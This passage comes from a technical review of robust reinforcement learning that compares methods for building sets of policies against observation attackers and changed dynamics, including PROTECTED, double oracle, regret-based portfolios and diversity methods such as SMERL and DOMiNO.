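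Most of these policies are redundant, so pruning might be expected to leave a manageable set. Liu and colleagues show with a second example that it sometimes can't. The example starts with a task that lasts one step. The true state is s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 if it chooses a₁ in s₁ or a₂ in s₂, and 0 otherwise. The attacker either displays the true state or swaps the two states. There are four deterministic policies:

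| Policy | True state displayed | States swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the display | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse the display | 0 | 1 |
| Always choose a₁ | ½ | ½ |
| Always choose a₂ | ½ | ½ |

Every policy is a mixture of these four, so its return when the attacker displays the true state and its return when the attacker swaps the states add up to 1. At least one of these returns is therefore at most ½, whereas the best possible return is 1 in both cases. A set with only one policy thus has a gap of at least ½.

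The full example repeats this task for H steps, and each new state is equally likely to be s₁ or s₂, whatever the agent did. The attacker's plan specifies, for each step, whether to swap the states. Each of the 2ᴴ possible plans has its own best response, which trusts the displayed state when there is no swap, reverses it when there is one, and earns H. The history of displayed states doesn't help the agent detect swaps, because both states are equally likely to appear whether or not the attacker swaps them.

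Now take any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies, each written as a mixture of deterministic policies. Each mixture can put more than half its weight on at most one of the 2ᴴ best responses, so at least one best response has no more than half the weight in every mixture. Against the attacker for which that response is best, each policy in the set follows some other deterministic policy at least half the time, and any other deterministic policy loses at least ½ on average. Every policy in the set therefore earns at most H − ¼, and the gap is at least ¼.

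A loss of ¼ is small when the maximum return is H, but very small sets lose much more. For example, a set might contain only two policies, one that always trusts the display and one that always reverses it. This set is perfect against an attacker that never swaps the states and against one that always does. If the attacker swaps them at every second step, both policies earn only half the maximum return.

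The bound applies to agents that choose among complete, fixed policies. In this example, an agent that saw its reward at every step could trust the display for one episode and learn when the attacker swapped the states. If the attacker then repeated its plan, the agent could assume the opposite of what the display showed at those steps and earn the maximum. So the task is easy for an agent that can build a new policy from what it has learned, even though an agent choosing from a set would need 2ᴴ policies.

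If the bound applied to a robot's episode of 1,000 steps, five policies would be far too few. Liu and colleagues have not identified the conditions under which a small set is enough, so they test the effect of set size experimentally.

### Attackers as objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks whose goals conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir that has to produce power and supply irrigation without flooding the shore. Each policy has one return per objective, just as each policy in the four-policy example has one return per condition. Much of the theory of policy sets still applies if attackers replace objectives.

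One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. If A, B and D were the only three policies, all of them would be on the front, because neither A nor B beats D in both columns. Liu and colleagues' definition allows mixing, which removes D, so it corresponds to the convex hull rather than the Pareto front. In this literature, the convex hull contains the policies that maximise a weighted sum of the objectives for some choice of weights, which here correspond to how often each attacker appears. C is on the hull because it is best when q is between 1/3 and 1/2, whereas D is not best for any q.

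A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. A set with zero optimality gap is a convex coverage set, possibly with redundant policies added. As Hayes and colleagues note, a finite coverage set always exists if there are finitely many deterministic policies, even though the hull is usually infinite when policies can randomise. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes the geometry behind this. The achievable combinations of returns form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces), the convex hull of the deterministic policies' returns, and any weighted sum of returns has its maximum at a corner.

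According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), mixing policies from a coverage set produces the rest of the Pareto front, provided the mixed policies are neighbours on the front. In the four-policy example, A and C are neighbours, and so are C and B. A and B are not, and the line of their mixtures passes below C.

Mixing also matters when the designer's goal is not a weighted sum, as with the worst-case return. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the optimum can then lie inside a face of the polytope. With only A and B, the agent can guarantee 4 by always using B, but 5.64 by drawing A with probability 3/11.

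The two fields often measure the quality of a set differently. A common measure in multi-objective work is the hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area covered by the rectangles between a reference point and each policy's returns. Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume is 44 for {A, C} and 40 for {A, B}, so {A, C} scores higher, although its optimality gap is almost three times as large. Hayes and colleagues criticise the hypervolume because it does not correspond to any benefit for the user.

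They prefer the additive ε-metric, the smallest ε for which every point on the Pareto front has a member of the set within ε of it on all objectives at once. For {A, B}, ε is 3. The hardest point to match is (7, 5), reached by using C three-quarters of the time and A otherwise. A falls 3 short of it under attack, and B falls 3 short when there is no attack. The optimality gap is only 4/11 because there the agent can use a different member against each attacker.

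In Hayes and colleagues' setting, users know their preferences by the time they have to choose a policy. In the reservoir example, a local council could look at the options and pick one. Some methods train a single network that takes the preference weights as an input, so it can change its behaviour as soon as preferences change. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) is a recent example. An agent under attack has no such input, because nobody tells it how often each attacker will appear.

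The attackers also change the dynamics the agent experiences, whereas the objectives in ordinary multi-objective problems have different rewards but share the same transition function. That shared function lets the designer add the weighted rewards for any choice of weights and solve a single ordinary MDP. Adding up the rewards under different attackers does not produce an ordinary MDP, because the transition functions differ.

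This difference can make the problem much harder. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), when several models share their transition probabilities, maximising the weighted sum can recover every Pareto-optimal policy, and these policies need no memory. When the transition probabilities differ, maximising the weighted sum can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

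*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves a related result for episodes as short as three steps. Given a collection of MDPs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any single policy reaches a given average reward across all of them. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each state stands for a variable and the action sets it to true or false. Because the same policy is used in every MDP, it must give each variable the same value wherever it appears, and finding values that satisfy the whole puzzle is hard. Even guaranteeing slightly more than seven-eighths of the best average reward is NP-hard.

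These results concern the hardest cases, so they do not show that a particular robot task is intractable. But they support Liu and colleagues' view that existing multi-objective methods, which rely on shared dynamics, are poorly suited to finding policies against attackers.

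## Training a set against attackers: the iterative discovery of non-dominated policies

Existing multi-objective methods rely on shared dynamics, so Liu and colleagues wrote a new training algorithm for PROTECTED. It starts with one policy and, in each round, searches for the policy that the current set is least able to replace and adds it to the set.

### The search for the next policy

Suppose the set already contains π¹, …, πᵏ. Ideally, the next policy would solve

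max_π min_ω max_ν [J(π, ν) − E_{π′∼ω} J(π′, ν)],

where ω is a mixture of the existing policies. The bracket contains the new policy's lead over the mixture against attacker ν. For each candidate π, the objective considers the mixture that comes closest to replacing it, and the attacker against which that mixture falls furthest short. The candidate with the largest remaining lead, f, joins the set.

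By the earlier minimax argument, f equals the set's optimality gap. A round that solved this problem exactly would therefore measure the gap and add the policy whose absence from the set causes it.

The problem is hard to solve in this form because the right mixture depends on how every possible attacker would respond to it. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the last two operations, so that the attacker comes first and the mixture second. No mixture can earn more against a known attacker than its best member does, so finding the mixture now just means finding the best existing policy:

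max_π max_ν [J(π, ν) − maxᵢ J(πⁱ, ν)].

### The training loop

Each round starts with a new policy π and an attacker ν, both of them neural networks, and repeats three steps:

1. Run every existing policy against the current attacker and find the one with the highest average return, π*.
2. Adjust the attacker to increase J(π, ν) − J(π*, ν).
3. Adjust the new policy with PPO to increase J(π, ν).

After a fixed number of repetitions, π joins the set and the next round begins. Step 3 leaves out π* because changing π does not affect π*'s reward.

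The attacker in step 2 has to find a disturbance that the new policy can handle and the existing ones can't. It can widen the difference in return by helping the new policy as well as by hurting the others. In max-min training, by contrast, the attacker minimises the agent's return, so the ideal attacker makes the robot fall as soon as possible. An attacker that makes every policy fall is useless here, because the new policy then has no lead over the old ones. In the first round there are no existing policies to compare with, so the ideal attacker is the one that gives the agent the highest return.

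The set can include policies for mild attacks or no attack because the objective counts a lead of 500 equally whether the attack is weak or strong.

The new policy and the attacker also share an objective, since both updates increase the same difference. In ATLA-PPO, they have opposite objectives and are trained alternately, which *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) says doubles the number of training steps. PROTECTED still has to train an attacker, but improving the attacker doesn't undo the policy's progress.

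### Four policies found in turn

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with two attackers, ν¹ and ν². They plot each policy as a point, with its return against ν¹ on the horizontal axis and its return against ν² on the vertical axis. The algorithm then finds four policies on the outer edge of the achievable region:

1. The first policy is the one with the highest return against either attacker. In the picture this is the rightmost point, which has the highest return against ν¹.
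2. No policy can beat the first one against ν¹, so the largest lead must be against ν². The second policy is therefore the uppermost point.
3. Mixtures of these two policies lie on the line segment between them. The third policy is the point furthest beyond this segment.
4. The fourth policy is the point furthest beyond the segment between the second and third. The mixture that comes closest to replacing it does not use the first policy.

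In the last two steps, the closest mixture is the one that trails the new policy by the same amount against both attackers. Liu and colleagues note that real problems can be much more complicated than this picture.

The same process applies to the earlier example with four policies, where the rewards without an attack and under a strong attack were (10, 2) for A, (4, 7) for B, (6, 6) for C and (6, 5) for D. The process adds A first because it earns the most without an attack, and then B, which leads A by 5 under attack. C, the policy that max-min training would choose, is added third and last, with a lead of 4/11 over the closest mixture of A and B. D then has no lead, so it is never added.

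### Whether the reordering loses anything

In the main text, Liu and colleagues justify the swap by weak duality, which guarantees only that the reordered problem's value is no higher than the original's. If it were lower, the search could find nothing even though the set still lacked a useful policy. In the appendix, however, they prove strong duality, so the two values are equal. The proof relies on the attacker being able to choose its rule at random at the start of each episode.

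If the attacker had to be always absent or always present, A or B would beat C in both cases, so the reordered search would never add C to {A, B}, even though no mixture of A and B can replace it. If the attacker can appear at random, the search can find C, which has a lead of 4/11.

Strong duality therefore holds in theory, but a trained attacker is usually a single network, which may be unable to randomise in this way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east in a steady wind from the north or the south. A deterministic attacker produces one wind or the other, and the robot learns to lean against it. If the attacker adds randomness at each step, the gusts largely cancel out. Neither attacker teaches the robot to expect a steady wind from an unknown side.

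Their example concerns forces on the robot, but the same limit probably applies to attacks on observations. PROTECTED may therefore be maximising only a lower bound in practice, and it could miss policies like C that are useful mainly when the attacker is unpredictable.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance δ above zero, the lead f falls to δ or less after finitely many rounds. The set's optimality gap is then at most δ.

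The proof is a pigeonhole argument. It divides the range of possible returns, from 0 to H, into intervals of width δ. Each policy's return against each deterministic attacker falls into one of these intervals, so with M such attackers there are about (H/δ)ᴹ possible combinations. After more rounds than that, two policies must share a combination, so their returns differ by at most δ against every attacker. The later policy therefore had a lead of at most δ when it joined.

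This bound is enormous even for tiny tasks. Suppose a task has three steps and two states, and the attacker can display either state as the other. The attacker then has four possible rules at each step, so there are 4³ = 64 deterministic attackers. With δ = 0.3, the bound is about 10⁶⁴ rounds.

Counting policies gives a much better bound. Liu and colleagues show that at least one solution to the objective is always a deterministic policy. If every round adds a new deterministic policy, the process must end when there are none left to add. With two actions, the three-step task has 16,384 deterministic policies. That is still far too many to train, and the example with swapped states showed that some tasks do need a set that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Neither count gives a finite bound for a robot, because its states are continuous.

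A second result bounds the size of the finished set. If the smallest set with no optimality gap has K* policies, the process ends within K* + 1 rounds, and the last round finds no useful policy. In the example, K* is 3, and the process ends in the fourth round with policies A, B and C.

This result requires the objective to have a unique solution in every round. Suppose there were a fifth policy, E, that earned 10 without an attack and 0 under attack. A and E would tie in the first round, where only a policy's highest return counts. If the algorithm picked E, it would then add B, A and C, and end with four policies. It would keep E even though A makes it redundant, because it never removes a policy. Strictly, the condition almost never holds, because two policies that differ only in situations that never arise always tie. Those ties are harmless because the policies earn the same returns,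 but a tie like the one between A and E can leave a redundant policy in the set.

Both results also assume that each round finds the best policy and attacker. PPO and PA-AD improve their networks gradually and are not guaranteed to find either. Suppose the set is {A} and the attacker is absent at first. PPO may then turn the new policy into a copy of A, which has no lead over A against any attacker. No small change to the policy or the attacker increases the lead, so the round ends with a measured lead of zero, although the gap is 5.

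### Settings and training cost

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the attacker with PA-AD but used the difference in returns as its objective. They stopped at five policies instead of continuing until the lead fell below a tolerance.

The first policy trained for 5 million steps on Ant and 2.5 million on each of the other three tasks. Each later policy started as a copy of the one before it and trained for half as many steps as the first. Training five policies took 15 million steps on Ant and 7.5 million on each of the other tasks, three times as many as the first policy alone. Liu and colleagues report a total running time about twice that of PA-ATLA-PPO or WocaR-PPO.

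Starting from a copy saves time because the new policy can already walk. However, the copy initially performs no better than the set, so the round depends on finding an attacker against which the new policy can improve. Otherwise, the round may end with a near-duplicate of an existing policy.

### Raising the worst case instead

Before PROTECTED, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, built sets for agents whose reward changes while the dynamics stay the same. Each reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how much of each kind of object the agent collects. If ψ(π) lists the average amount of each feature that policy π collects, discounted over time, then its return under weights w is w · ψ(π). The aim is to find a set that solves

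max_Π̃ min_w max_{π∈Π̃} w · ψ(π),

where w can be any vector of length at most 1. The agent knows the reward at deployment and uses the best policy for it, so the objective is the set's return under the least favourable reward.

The algorithm first trains a policy for a random reward. It then finds the weights under which the set's best policy earns the least, and trains a new policy for the reward with those weights. If the new policy earns more than the existing ones, it joins the set and the process repeats. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

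With exact training, each policy added to the set strictly raises the set's worst-case return. When the algorithm stops, no policy can achieve a higher return under the worst-case weights than the set already does, so no other set, however large, can have a better worst case.

Fixed dynamics make this search much easier than PROTECTED's. Once the designer has estimated ψ for a policy, a short calculation gives that policy's return under any reward. Finding the worst weights is a convex problem that standard software can solve. PROTECTED has to run new episodes whenever the attacker changes, and its search can get stuck.

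Zahavy and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where the agent collects or avoids objects. They measured the average return over 500 random rewards, although the method optimises only the worst case. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that chose the training rewards at random and one that chose them one feature at a time. Their method needed two policies to reach an average of 0.07, while the simpler methods each needed four. To reach 0.1, it needed four policies, while the simpler methods needed seven and nine. On simulated bodies such as a cheetah and a walker, it produced a variety of gaits and postures.

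The two methods differ most in which policies must be kept. When applied to attackers in the four-policy example, starting with A, Zahavy and colleagues' criterion also adds B, which raises the set's worst-case return from 2 to 5.64, and then C, which raises it to 6. But C alone guarantees 6. To save memory, Zahavy and colleagues allow the designer to discard any policy that is not among the best under the current worst-case reward, which here could remove both A and B. PROTECTED's criterion requires keeping both, because discarding them would raise the optimality gap from 0 to 4.

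A worst-case criterion can also end the search early. Zahavy and colleagues' features are never negative, so if each weight could range from −1 to 1, setting them all to −1 would give the worst reward for every policy. The algorithm would train a policy for that reward and then stop, with at most two policies in the set. The same could happen with attackers if one attack were the most damaging to every policy.

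### Agents and attackers as players in a game

Another way to build a set is the double oracle algorithm, which comes from game theory and dates from 2003. It keeps a list of strategies for each player in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss. It computes a Nash equilibrium over these lists, which is a pair of mixtures of the listed strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only its own mixture. Each player then adds its best response to the other's mixture to its list, and the process repeats until neither player has a better strategy to add.

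*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies this idea to large games with policy space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO trains the best responses with reinforcement learning and uses simulated play to fill in a table of how each strategy performs against each of the other player's strategies.

Like PROTECTED's theorem, the guarantee depends on exact solutions. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes that double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the full game when the best responses are exact, but its own method approximates them with deep reinforcement learning policies. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), an approximate search leads only to an approximate equilibrium.

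*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses PSRO to train robust robots. Four of PROTECTED's five authors also worked on this paper. Its method, GRAD, builds one population of agents and another of attackers, and returns an equilibrium mixture of each. The convergence proof also relies on counting deterministic policies, and assumes a finite number of steps and actions. On one graphics processor, training took about 20 hours (10 million steps) for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and about 40 hours (20 million steps) for Ant.

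GRAD's attackers are also limited in how much they can change the perturbation from one step to the next. Wind, for example, seldom reverses direction instantly. This limit only removes options, so it cannot make the best possible attack stronger. Against WocaR-PPO, however, trained attackers did more damage with a tight limit than with a loose one. Liang and colleagues suggest that having fewer choices makes good attacks easier to find.

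In one test, the limit applied to the average perturbation over the last ten steps. GRAD's return on Walker2d was 3,134, compared with 2,619 for WocaR-PPO and 2,137 for PA-ATLA-PPO. Across five tasks, its return was 5% to 36% higher than that of the better of these two. However, GRAD had trained against attackers with a similar limit, and the alternating methods had trained for only 2 million steps on some tasks.

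GRAD and PROTECTED can find the same policies but use them differently. Suppose double oracle starts with A and no attack in the four-policy example. It adds the strong attack, then B, then C. In the final equilibrium, A and B remain in the population, but the agent always uses C because C guarantees 6 and no mixture guarantees more. Without an attack, this agent earns 6 per episode, whereas PROTECTED's selector could learn to use A and earn 10.

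Double oracle and PROTECTED can also produce different sets. Suppose policy P earns 10 without an attack and 2 under attack, while policy Q earns 7 and 6. Attacking lowers both returns, so an attacker has no reason not to attack. If double oracle starts with Q and the attack, neither player can improve, so P is never added. PROTECTED would choose P first and then Q.

This contrast is smaller in practice because Liang and colleagues raise the attack budget gradually from zero during the first half of training, so their agents also encounter weak attacks. They report natural returns comparable to those of other robust methods.

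Some methods train against a population of attackers but produce a single policy that has to cope with all of them, which leaves a selector nothing to choose between. Vinitsky and colleagues train one agent against several attackers, drawing one at random for each episode. Each attacker learns to reduce the agent's return, and if the agent adapts too closely to one of them, another can exploit the resulting weakness. In their experiments, agents trained against a population were robust to new attackers that could exploit agents trained against a single attacker.

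Game-based training can also aim for low regret, which brings it closer to PROTECTED. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) studies capture-the-flag games in which one team lacks information that its opponent can exploit. It argues that an ordinary equilibrium gives that team no guarantee if the hidden conditions become more or less common than expected, and develops a version of double oracle based on minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the team's result and the best it could have achieved in the same conditions, so a strategy that does well in easy conditions can be worth adding even if it does not improve the worst-case result.

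## Training diverse policies for changed dynamics

PROTECTED and the game-based methods train against an attacker, but changes in dynamics such as a slippery floor or a broken joint don't involve one. The right approach then depends on what the designer knows about the change. If the designer can describe the possible dynamics, perhaps with one or two unknown parameters, they can compute policies for different parameter values and measure how much return each policy loses at the other values. If they have only one training environment and can't predict what will change, they can train policies that solve the task in different ways, so that one of them may still work after the change.

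### When the designer knows the possible dynamics

Engelen and colleagues assume that the designer knows a set U of possible transition functions. The agent does not know which of them, u, is the true one, but u stays fixed throughout deployment. The robust regret of a portfolio Π̃, their name for a policy set, is

Rreg(Π̃) = max_{u∈U} [ V*(u) − max_{π∈Π̃} V(π, u) ].

V(π, u) is the expected discounted return of policy π under u, and V*(u) is the highest such return any policy can achieve under u.

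This is the optimality gap with environments in place of attackers. The main difference is that an attacker can appear in some episodes and not others, whereas the dynamics here stay the same across episodes. So if the two conditions in the earlier four-policy example were fixed environments, {A, B} would have a robust regret of zero.

Regret also avoids a weakness of worst-case return by counting only losses that a better policy could have prevented. Worst-case training concentrates on environments that are hard for every policy, even if the choice of policy hardly matters there.

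Engelen and colleagues give the example of an actuator that slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The controller can use one of nine calibrations, c = 0, 1/8, …, 1, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². If the portfolio contains only c = 1/2, the worst cases are p = 0 and p = 1. In both cases, the best calibration would always succeed, while c = 1/2 succeeds with probability 3/4, so the regret is 1/4. With the three calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1, the worst cases are p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, and the regret falls to 1/16. With five evenly spaced calibrations from 0 to 1, it falls to 1/64.

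Where the policies lie also matters. Together, the calibrations 1/4 and 3/4 also achieve a regret of 1/16, because every slip level is within 1/4 of one of them, but each has a regret of 9/16 on its own. A designer therefore can't judge a portfolio by its members' individual regrets and has to compare the members in each environment.

The agent could instead keep a belief about the dynamics, update it after every step and use it to plan. This makes better use of what the agent observes, but the planning is intractable outside special cases. A portfolio moves the heavy computation to before deployment.

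### How hard it is to check a portfolio

For any one environment, standard algorithms quickly find the best possible return and the return of each policy in the portfolio. But U usually contains infinitely many environments, and the worst one need not be at the edge of the set.

Suppose each attempt at a task fails with unknown probability x. One policy tries again after a failure, and the other gives up. The two policies earn the same when x is 0, because both succeed on the first attempt, and when x is 1, because neither ever succeeds. For any x in between, the policy that tries again earns more. With the rewards and discounting that Engelen and colleagues use, the difference is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. A designer who tested only x = 0 and x = 1 would wrongly conclude that the two policies were interchangeable.

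Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether a portfolio's regret is below a given threshold is ∀ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a formula built from polynomial inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. This holds even if the policies are deterministic, no state can recur before the end, and the uncertainty about each action is independent of the rest. Under that independence assumption, finding a single policy's worst-case return takes only polynomial time.

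Finding a portfolio of at most k policies that meets the threshold is ∃∀ℝ-complete in general. The designer has to decide whether some choice of action probabilities for the policies lets the portfolio meet the threshold in every possible environment. The problem is NP-hard even for a single policy (k = 1). Both the general problem and the single-policy case can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, but the known methods can take exponential time. An efficient method that works for every problem is therefore very unlikely, though good approximations may exist for particular problems.

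### Building a portfolio in practice

Engelen and colleagues use a simple approximation:

1. Divide the range of each unknown parameter into ten parts. Two parameters give 100 cells.
2. Compute the best policy for the midpoint of each cell.
3. Evaluate every policy on every cell by subtracting its lowest return in the cell from the best return at the midpoint. Each policy then has a profile of 100 losses.
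4. Group the profiles into K clusters, and keep the policy closest to the centre of each cluster.

At deployment, a selector called UCB tries the K policies, favouring those that have done well or had few trials. The clustering compares policies only by their losses, so it treats two policies that act very differently as duplicates if they have the same loss in every cell. The clustering also does not directly minimise the portfolio's regret, so it may miss the best portfolio.

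The experiments test the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a controller manages the temperature, humidity and job queue of a data centre without knowing how well the cooling works or how strongly the surroundings heat the room. The rewards are penalties that can total at most 2,080. In the second, a drone flies to a landing pad past obstacles. A short, low route exposes it to sideways wind, and a longer, high route exposes it to the risk of losing altitude. The return is the discounted probability of landing.

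The table gives the largest regret over 1,000 randomly drawn environments, averaged over three repetitions.

| Task | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone task | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Medium drone task | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Large drone task | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Data centre | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

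The second policy brings the largest improvement on every task. On the drone tasks this is probably because there are two main routes. Building the portfolios took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes on a laptop.

The one-policy column understates how well a single policy can do, because the clustering picks the policy with the most typical losses rather than the one with the lowest regret. Engelen and colleagues also report the single candidate that does best in its worst cell. It scores 0.039 on the small drone task, already below the 0.053 in the table, so a second policy probably adds little there. On the other three tasks, this candidate scores worse than even the one-policy portfolio. But its scores come from a stricter calculation, which uses each policy's lowest return within a cell, so they don't show that a portfolio is better.

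The regrets in the table also apply only if the agent already uses the right policy. With ten policies to choose from in the data centre, only about half the runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trial episodes. The other runs lost very little, because the policies they mistook for it were almost as good. But 10,000 episodes of the eight-second walking task would take 22 hours, so a robot needs a faster way to choose or a smaller portfolio.

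### Several solutions from one environment

Designers often have a single simulator or robot and no list of possible changes. Kumar and colleagues developed SMERL for this case, and they illustrate the idea with an agent that learns several paths through a forest.

A single network represents all the policies. It has an extra input z, which takes one of five values and stays the same for a whole episode, so each value selects one policy. A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess z from the states the agent visits. In each state s, the agent can earn a bonus of

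log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true z, and p(z) is 1/5. The bonus is zero if the discriminator can only guess at random, and about 1.6 if it is certain. The policies therefore learn to visit different states.

Without a further condition, one policy could be distinctive simply because it falls over. SMERL's objective is therefore

maximise I(τ; z) subject to R(π_z) ≥ R(π*) − ε for every z.

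I(τ; z) is the mutual information between z and the trajectory τ. It measures how well the policy can be identified from an episode. R is the return in the training environment, and R(π*) is the best return of an ordinary agent trained beforehand. In practice, a policy gets the bonus only while its return is within ε of R(π*).

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough values of z and under some assumptions, this objective produces the set with the best worst-case return over a particular family of changed environments. The best policy for each of these environments must achieve a return within ε of the optimum in the training environment and produce the same trajectories in both environments. A blocked path in the forest meets both conditions if another path is nearly as short, because the agent walks along that path exactly as before. A slippery floor fails the second condition because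 it alters the trajectory of almost every gait. The guarantee therefore covers changes that rule out some solutions but don't affect others.

In simulation, Kumar and colleagues added an obstacle, pushed on a joint for a few steps, or disabled some motors for a while. The agent tried each of its five policies for one episode and kept the best. SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training on all three robots and all three kinds of change. Five policies trained without the bonus also beat a single policy in eight of the nine combinations of robot and change, so part of the benefit comes from having several policies to choose from. Under the largest changes, every method failed on most tasks.

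They also report how each SMERL policy performed when a force pushed on a HalfCheetah robot that had to reach a goal. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
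| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 is the best without a force but the second worst at 300. Policy 3 is the worst without a force and the best at 500 and 700. Return in training is therefore a poor guide to which policy will do well when a force is applied. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, since policy 3 does better at 500 than at 300.

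### Measuring the distance between policies

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, replaced the discriminator with a direct measure of distance. They describe each policy i by ψⁱ, the average of certain features of the states it visits, such as the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. DOMiNO then solves

maximise ½ Σᵢ min_{j≠i} ‖ψⁱ − ψʲ‖² subject to every policy having a return of at least αv*.

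Each policy's contribution to the sum depends on its distance to its nearest neighbour. The first policy learns from the task reward alone, and its return serves as v*. The others also receive a bonus for features that take them further from their nearest neighbour. DOMiNO gives more weight to the task reward if a policy's return falls below the threshold, and more weight to the bonus if the return is safely above it.

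With α = 0.9 and a reward for standing upright, DOMiNO produced ten ways of standing. Some policies stood on both legs or with the legs apart, others lifted one leg forwards or backwards, and one stamped. Lowering α allowed more variety. In another version, the bonus disappears once neighbouring policies are a chosen distance apart, so the designer can set how diverse the policies are as well as the required return.

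In an early test of adaptation, Zahavy and colleagues changed the simulated walker's body or surroundings, or periodically disabled two of its joints. They ran each of the ten policies for ten trial episodes, picked the best, and measured its return over 40 more. Under small changes, it did about as well as a single policy trained in the usual way. Under larger ones, its return was 1.5 to 2 times the single policy's. This ratio excludes any return lost during the 100 trial episodes, and it can be high even when both returns are low. They presented the test as a check on their approach and did not claim that it outperformed other methods.

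### Varying the network instead of the behaviour

Policies can also differ in ways that do not show in training. Suppose a robot has two sensors that normally agree. One policy may rely on the first and another on the second, and they will behave identically until a sensor fails. A bonus for visiting different states does not encourage this kind of difference.

Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore vary the numbers inside the network. They train two sets of network parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, together with all the blends between them:

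θ = zθ₁ + (1 − z)θ₂, with z between 0 and 1.

Each round of training samples several values of z, runs the corresponding policies with PPO, and adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ so that policies along the whole line earn a high return. A penalty on the similarity between θ₁ and θ₂ prevents the line from shrinking to a point. At deployment, the agent tries the policies at evenly spaced values of z and keeps the best one. The number of policies it tries can vary without further training.

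They compared the line with DIAYN+R, which adds a discriminator bonus to the task reward but sets no minimum return. Each method could try ten policies. Over 16 changed versions of HalfCheetah, the average return was 10,589 for the line, 9,680 for DIAYN+R and 7,697 for a single policy. Over 15 versions of Ant, the averages were 4,031, 3,759 and 3,338, in the same order. DIAYN+R did better than the line on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 168 against 150. The agent can balance the pole equally well at different positions on the track, so behaving differently doesn't lower the return.

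Gaya and colleagues conclude that policies with different parameters usually work better than policies forced to behave differently. Their experiments only partly support this, because a larger diversity bonus lowered DIAYN+R's return in training on Ant from 7,739 to 4,430. Its policies may have adapted badly because they were worse to begin with, and a constraint keeping them near-optimal might have prevented the drop.

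They also trained a classifier to recognise which of five policies had produced a trajectory. In the training environment, it was right 82% of the time for policies on the line and 100% for DIAYN+R. In changed environments, its accuracy for the policies on the line rose to 87%, so some differences between the policies appear only after the change.

### Archives of behaviours

The methods above train a few policies, or a line of them. Quality-diversity methods, which grew out of evolutionary computation, collect hundreds or thousands. The best-known is MAP-Elites (2015). The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how a policy acts. For a two-legged robot, it could be the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. MAP-Elites divides the possible descriptors into cells, then repeatedly alters an existing policy, runs the result, and finds the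 cell that matches its behaviour. The new policy enters the archive if that cell is empty or if the new policy earns more reward than the one already there.

A policy competes only with others that behave similarly, so a policy that hops slowly stays in the archive if it is the best hopping policy found. SMERL and DOMiNO would reject it because its reward is too low.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) removes the need to choose the descriptor by hand. It summarises how often each policy visits different combinations of states and actions, then uses the few directions in which the policies vary most as the descriptor. It gives policies with higher returns more weight when finding these directions, and updates the descriptor as the archive grows.

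Adaptation was tested in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, by changing the friction or the robot's mass and measuring the return of the best policy in each collection. These returns were summed over the whole range of changes, so a higher total means better adaptation. AutoQD's total was 9% higher than the runner-up's in both the friction and mass tests. This result assumes the agent has already found the best policy, which takes a long search in an archive of thousands of policies.

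AutoQD had more trouble on HalfCheetah, where it found many different but slow ways of sliding forwards with tiny joint movements. On Walker2d, its descriptor overemphasized the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

### A damaged robot

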